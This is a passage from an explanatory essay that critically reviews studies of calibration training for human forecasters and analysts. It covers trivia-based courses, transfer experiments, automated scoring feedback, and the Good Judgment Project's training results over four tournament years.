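
Kelly and Mandel think the course mainly shifted trainees' confidence. Trainees became less confident on both kinds of question, which improved their calibration where they had been overconfident and worsened it where they had not. The course would have looked highly effective if tested only with the interval questions, and harmful if tested only with the two-choice questions. The course material fits this interpretation. It focuses on overconfidence, and its tables for explaining the results have two grades of overconfidence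 but only one of underconfidence. The technique of assuming that you are wrong can also lower confidence that is already too low.

The researchers also point out that the analysts who gained most on one kind of question were not the ones who gained most on the other (r = −0.06), and they take this as further evidence against a general improvement in judgement. It seems weaker evidence than the opposite movements, because with 20 questions of each kind, luck alone can move a person's score by ten points or more, which could hide a link between the gains. Luck could also hide a link between the changes in overconfidence on the two tasks. These should have gone together if the course simply made some people much more cautious and others only slightly, but they did not (r = −0.10).

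The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking a similar test twice. The second test also came too soon to show whether the gain on interval questions lasted even a month.

Averaged across the two tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. That average would have suggested near-perfect calibration, because overconfidence on one task cancelled underconfidence on the other. Errors can also cancel across people. In a 2025 guide to better decisions, the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, presents calibration tests of its own staff from 2017 to 2022. The staff do well on average, which the team attributes to underconfident colleagues balancing overconfident ones. These data do not test training, and the guide's claim that people can learn calibration rests on other researchers' studies, including Kelly and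 Mandel's.

### Does trivia practice transfer?

In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren studied expert bridge players and found that they were almost perfectly calibrated about the contracts they bid. He argued that feedback teaches little when the questions are unrelated. Every bridge hand is new, but the cards and rules are the same, so players can learn something about similar hands from a failed contract. Learning that a 747 has a wingspan of 196 feet doesn't help someone judge whether Napoleon came from Corsica.

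Keren's argument is strongest for outcome feedback. Performance feedback on unrelated questions can still show people that they are too confident in general, but it doesn't help them tell which of their next ten answers to trust. If Keren is right, trivia practice should shift people's overall confidence and do little else.

Bornstein and Zickafoose published an experiment in 1999 that fits this prediction. They trained people on general-knowledge questions and then tested their eyewitness memory. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) reports that the training reduced overconfidence about the eyewitness questions but did not improve calibration or resolution.

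Babadimas and colleagues tested whether training on trivia carries over to a professional subject, using 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates at the University of Adelaide. Everyone first gave 80% ranges for 30 trivia questions. The researchers then emailed 27 of them a document with their individual calibration curve, a plot of their ranges against the true answers, and advice to give wider ranges. Two failed a quiz on the document and were moved to the control group, which left 25 trained people and 29 controls. Everyone then answered 20 more trivia questions and 20 on petroleum engineering, such as how much stiffer a stiff sandstone is than coal.

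In the trained group, the share of true values inside the ranges rose from 42% to 59% on trivia, still well short of 80%. The 29 controls stayed at about half across repeated tests, which makes it less likely that retesting explains the large gain in Kelly and Mandel's study. On petroleum engineering questions, the trained group reached 50%, no better than the controls.

The researchers note that 50% is significantly better than the trained group's starting point of 42%, and suggest that about half of the gain may have carried over. The comparison with the controls is more reliable, because the trained group happened to start slightly lower. But neither comparison is very reliable, because the researchers matched the groups on their first scores instead of assigning people at random, and the two people they moved into the control group had received the feedback. With so few people, they could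 also easily have missed a modest amount of transfer.

The students may also have failed to see that the advice applied to their own field. The researchers favour this explanation, and suggest telling people to use what they have learned. Hubbard does encourage trainees to apply the method to their work and keep score, so his course might do better than one emailed document. However, 31 of the 54 had already taken a university course that covered calibration and were no better calibrated than the rest, which is discouraging about whether training lasts.

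A larger study found some transfer to real events. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of general training in the more challenging version of an app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and the Brier score. The trained and untrained students being compared were alike on recorded characteristics, but they may have differed in ways that were not recorded. The researchers call the result a proof of concept that needs further testing. It is still better evidence of transfer than the Giga comparison, and it suggests that people can benefit without an instructor.

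Automated practice fared worse in two experiments from 2025. Software for such practice has to score each answer, and Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argued that a score for learners should do more than meet the usual requirement of rewarding honest probabilities. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested a score designed to be intuitive, with 610 people in one experiment and 871 in the other. Participants chose the more populous of two urban areas and stated their confidence. One group learned after each question whether they were right. Another also saw their score and, after each block of questions, learned how over- or underconfident they had been. There was also a control group.

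Neither kind of feedback improved calibration, even though participants practised on the same kind of question they were tested on. This is hard to reconcile with the 1980 experiments, in which one round of performance feedback was enough to improve calibration. But those trainees had an experimenter's help, and Martin and Mandel note that successful methods usually involve intensive sessions with experienced instructors. There may also have been little overconfidence to remove, since the Canadian analysts were already underconfident on the same kind of question. But training that improved people's judgement of their own knowledge should help the underconfident too.

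## The Good Judgment Project's training experiments, 2011 to 2015

The Good Judgment Project also trained people online without an instructor, but it taught them how to make a forecast instead of drilling them on trivia, then scored them for months on real events. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had set five university teams to compete at forecasting world politics. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office before 1 January 2012. Forecasters could change their probabilities until a question closed, and their Brier scores were averaged over all the days a forecast stood. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that after two years the project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the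 other four teams.

The project assigned its volunteers to training at random, which Hubbard did not do with the Giga analysts. In Year 1, Mellers and colleagues divided 1,593 people among nine conditions, combining each of three kinds of training (none, scenario training and probability training) with each of three ways of working (alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, and in a team). In Year 2, with 943 people, they kept only the most effective versions and compared probability training with no training, both for people working alone and for teams. Some of the untrained people in Year 2 had taken scenario training the year before, which would make the training look slightly less effective than it was.

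### What the course taught

The course took about 45 minutes in Year 1 and never more than an hour. Its main advice was to start from a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes are known. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 2003 claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Three of 18 countries in the Middle East had such weapons, so a forecaster would start from a base rate of about 17% and move up or down with the evidence. US intelligence agencies judged the claim nearly certain, and Chang and colleagues found no record that analysts had considered the base rate.

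Trainees also learned to average estimates from polls, models and experts, to extend past trends with care, and to update their forecasts in proportion to new evidence. They were taught the difference between calibration and resolution and warned about common biases, including overconfidence and looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes. In a short exercise much like the one in Hubbard's workshop, they stated their confidence in their answers to a knowledge test and then saw how accurate they had been. Calibration practice was only one part of this course in probabilistic reasoning, so the course's results can't be credited to it alone.

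Scenario training taught people to imagine a wider range of futures, question their assumptions and make sure their probabilities added up to 100%. The team merged the two courses in Year 2 and added a module on political reasoning in Year 3.

In September 2011, the project asked forecasters whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the two-sided Brier scale, where 2 is the worst possible score, and untrained people working alone did slightly better with 1.31. Good forecasting methods do worse on some questions, so only results over many questions can show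 whether the training worked.

### Accuracy in the first two years

Training improved accuracy in both years (p < .001 each time). Mellers and colleagues also broke down the scores by when people made their forecasts, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Average Brier score, untrained → probability training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, working alone | 0.44 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
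| Year 1, teams | 0.42 → 0.35 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.19 |
| Year 2, working alone | 0.46 → 0.42 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.26 → 0.24 |
| Year 2, teams | 0.38 → 0.40 | 0.32 → 0.28 | 0.16 → 0.16 |

Someone who says 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.50, and untrained people did only modestly better in the first week of a question. Training lowered their score by about a tenth. Scores improved more over time, with untrained people working alone in Year 1 going from 0.44 to 0.31 by a question's last week. In Year 1, training helped teams at least as much as people working alone. In Year 2 it helped teams less, and trained teams beat untrained teams only in the middle of the period a question was open.

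The gain remained statistically significant after Mellers and colleagues accounted for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question, so it did not come only from forecasting later or more often.

### Better calibration or better resolution?

Mellers and colleagues tested calibration and resolution, two parts of the Brier score, separately, and both improved with training. The evidence that calibration improved is borderline. The p-value was .04 in Year 1, so if training had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about 1 in 25 experiments. They report p < .05 for Year 2, but their test statistic corresponds to about .052. The evidence for resolution is stronger, with p below .001 in both years.

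Training accounts for about 0.4% of the variation between forecasters in calibration and about 2% in resolution, or about five times as much. Both shares are small because people differ for many other reasons. A smaller p-value does not by itself mean a larger effect, so these shares come from the test statistics, which can be converted into comparable effect sizes because the two tests used nearly the same people.

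Calibration had little room to improve. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 people over the first three years, measuring confidence as the probability each person gave to the outcome they thought most likely. Untrained people working alone were 64.9% confident and 60.7% right, so they were only about four points overconfident. Trained people working alone were 63.5% confident and 61.5% right, or two points overconfident. In teams, overconfidence was 2.8 points without training and 0.7 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

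Moore and colleagues call the training "astoundingly effective" because it halved overconfidence. That is an impressive proportion, but the reduction was only about two percentage points. Nearly two-thirds of it came from lower confidence, which looks like the shift seen in earlier studies. Training also did not reduce the variation in overconfidence among people working alone. The standard deviation was 9.4 points without training and 9.7 with it, so many trained people were probably still overconfident or underconfident, although some of that variation is due to luck.

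A rough calculation shows how little this shift could have contributed to accuracy. If people are overconfident by the same amount at every level, the calibration part of the two-sided Brier score is twice the square of that amount. Going from 4.3 points to 2.0 would then improve the score by

2(0.043² − 0.020²) ≈ 0.003

The training gains for people working alone were between 0.02 and 0.05 a year. Overconfidence was worst at the top of the scale, where forecasts made with complete certainty came true 84% of the time. The true contribution of calibration could therefore be several times larger than 0.003, though it would probably still be the smaller part of the gains.

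The results of scenario training also suggest that people can become better forecasters without becoming better calibrated. The training improved accuracy in Year 1, but Moore and colleagues found that it had no effect on calibration or overconfidence.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for gains in both parts of the score. It reanalyses the four tournament years with a model that separates three sources of error: bias, a general tendency to set probabilities too high or too low; noise, scatter unrelated to the outcome; and a lack of useful information. The team had designed the training to reduce bias. Satopää found that it had reduced noise instead, according to a statement that predates the paper and is quoted on Commoncog, a business blog.

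Random error in forecasts worsens both calibration and resolution. Suppose half of all events have a 60% chance of happening and half have an 80% chance. A forecaster who gives each event its true probability is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster sees the same evidence but is randomly ten points too high or too low, and so says 50%, 70% or 90%. The 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. The 70% forecasts mix both kinds of event, which halves resolution from 0.01 to 0.005. Averaging several estimates or starting from a base rate would reduce this error, and the course taught both. On this account, trained people did become better judges, mainly by being more consistent. They did not necessarily learn to interpret their own feelings of doubt, which is what calibration exercises try to teach.

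### Four years of results

Chang and colleagues followed the experiment to its end, for people who worked alone:

| | Untrained (people) | Trained (people) | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| Year 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| Year 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The Year 1 row leaves out the 113 people with scenario training, who gained 11%. For Year 4, the paper's text gives the trained group the worse average. This is a mistake, because the paper's results table has the same figures with the labels swapped, and its separate figures for new recruits also favour the trained group.

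Training helped in all four years, each time on a new set of questions. Everyone in a given year forecast the same events, so a few surprises could have favoured one group, but such luck is unlikely to explain the same result four years in a row. The gains were smaller in the last two years, despite a longer checklist and better graphics.

A weakness of Chang and colleagues' analysis is that they kept only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year. The project had put an average of 177 people in each Year 1 condition, so if the groups started at similar sizes, about 86% of the untrained people working alone passed this threshold, but only about 67% of those with probability training did. Mellers and colleagues had already noticed that trained people attempted fewer questions that year. If the threshold removed less committed trainees but kept their untrained counterparts,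 the trained group would look better than it was. This makes the exact percentages less certain, but it can't explain the whole gain, because Mellers and colleagues found a gain in Year 1 with almost everybody included, and Moore and colleagues counted anyone who had made a single valid forecast.

Part of the gain came from updating more often. Trained people made more forecasts per question in every year, for example 1.58 against 1.35 in Year 1 and 4.27 against 1.90 in Year 3, which let them use later news. Chang and colleagues estimated that this extra updating accounted for about a sixth of the training effect in Year 1. The estimate was statistically significant in Years 1 and 3 but not in Years 2 and 4, although they count three significant years in their discussion. People chose how often to update, so keen forecasters may simply have updated more and also forecast more accurately.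 Trained people did not spend more time overall. In Year 4 they reported 3.7 hours a week, against 4.1 for the untrained.

Chang and colleagues also tried to find out which lesson mattered. In Year 4, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles from the course they had used. Forecasts labelled with comparison classes, the course's term for reference classes, were the most accurate. Their average standardised score, where lower is better, was 0.17, compared with 0.37 for trained forecasts with no label and 0.49 for the untrained group. The political principles showed no benefit.

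These labels are weak evidence about cause, because people chose them for themselves and comparison classes may be easiest to find for questions that are easy anyway. For example, forecasts labeled as post-mortem analysis had by far the worst average, 1.04, presumably because people write post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong. Only 580 of the 6,714 explanations from trained people mentioned comparison classes. The advice is sensible and probably helped, but confirming that would take an experiment that taught different lessons to different groups.

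### Did the gain last?

Mellers and colleagues considered it remarkable that 45 minutes of training helped across two forecasting seasons of eight to ten months. There is good evidence that the benefit lasted within a season. Chang and colleagues found that trained people were more accurate than untrained people at both the start and the end of each year, and Moore and colleagues found no sign that the reduction in overconfidence faded over the months.

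The experiment is weaker evidence that the gain lasts from one year to the next, because returning forecasters probably took the course again. The project gave the training at the start of each forecasting year, revised it every year, and kept returning forecasters in the same condition where it could. *Research summary prediction polling*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, says the training took place once a year. In *The Amateur Forecaster's Diary Pt. 3* on IR Blog, Mathis Lohaus, a political scientist whom the project had promoted to its elite "superforecaster" group, mentions new training materials for the third season. The experiment therefore supports a gain that lasts about nine months, and the four-year record is better read as four repetitions of the experiment than as evidence that one course worked for four years.

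During those nine months, trainees could reread the modules whenever they liked. Everyone, trained or not, received updated Brier scores as questions closed and could see a leaderboard. Because both groups received this feedback, it cannot by itself explain the difference between them, but Moore and colleagues suggest it may have helped trainees retain the lessons. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees went at least three months without any feedback before their follow-up test. That is a harder test of memory, but their study had far fewer people and no random assignment.

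Forecasters who returned for another year were no more accurate than new ones, and people with one, two and three years in the tournament were about equally well calibrated. This weakens the idea that regular scores are enough to teach calibration. Forecasters may have started out so well calibrated that any improvement from practice was too small to detect, or political questions may close too slowly and differ too much for forecasters to learn much from their scores.

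### Other people and other questions

The volunteers were unusual. Everyone needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests before starting, and they were paid $150 in the first year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that those who stayed for two years scored almost as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Chang and colleagues found no consistent sign that training helped cleverer forecasters more, which is weak evidence that it could also help people of average ability. But few of their subjects were near average, and none had been required by an employer to take the training.

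The questions were also easier than those behind many real decisions. They had clear outcomes and stayed open for between three and four months on average, and forecasters could skip those they didn't like. *Summary of my participation in the Good Judgment Project*, an online discussion among participants, quotes one forecaster who learned to wait, because questions about a sudden crisis often became easy within weeks. A government deciding on a ten-year programme cannot wait like this. In Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which Moore and colleagues cite, experts were overconfident by more than 20 points when predicting long-term outcomes in their own fields. Training would have much more to correct in such cases, but the tournament did not test whether an hour's course could correct overconfidence that large.

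Still, the training improved forecasts across subjects ranging from Greek debt to North Korean nuclear tests, without teaching facts about any of them. The benefit was broader than in any of the trivia experiments, probably because the trainees practised on the same kind of problem that the course was about.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, now sells a longer course. In a handout for its two-day workshop, Good Judgment (2023) reports that participants' forecasts on its public website were 8% less accurate than the crowd's before the workshop and 9% more accurate afterwards. The comparison has no untrained group, and the questions before and after the workshop differed. Participants also made 6,989 forecasts after the workshop, compared with 1,563 before it, so practice and more frequent updating could explain some of the improvement.

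A much shorter lesson has helped professionals. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were heavily overconfident, and two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The training showed them data on patterns of overconfidence, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Earlier researchers had found that warning people did not work, so the data may have been more persuasive than a warning. Two minutes is too short to teach much about weighing evidence, so the officials most likely became less confident overall, which helps people who are as overconfident as they were.
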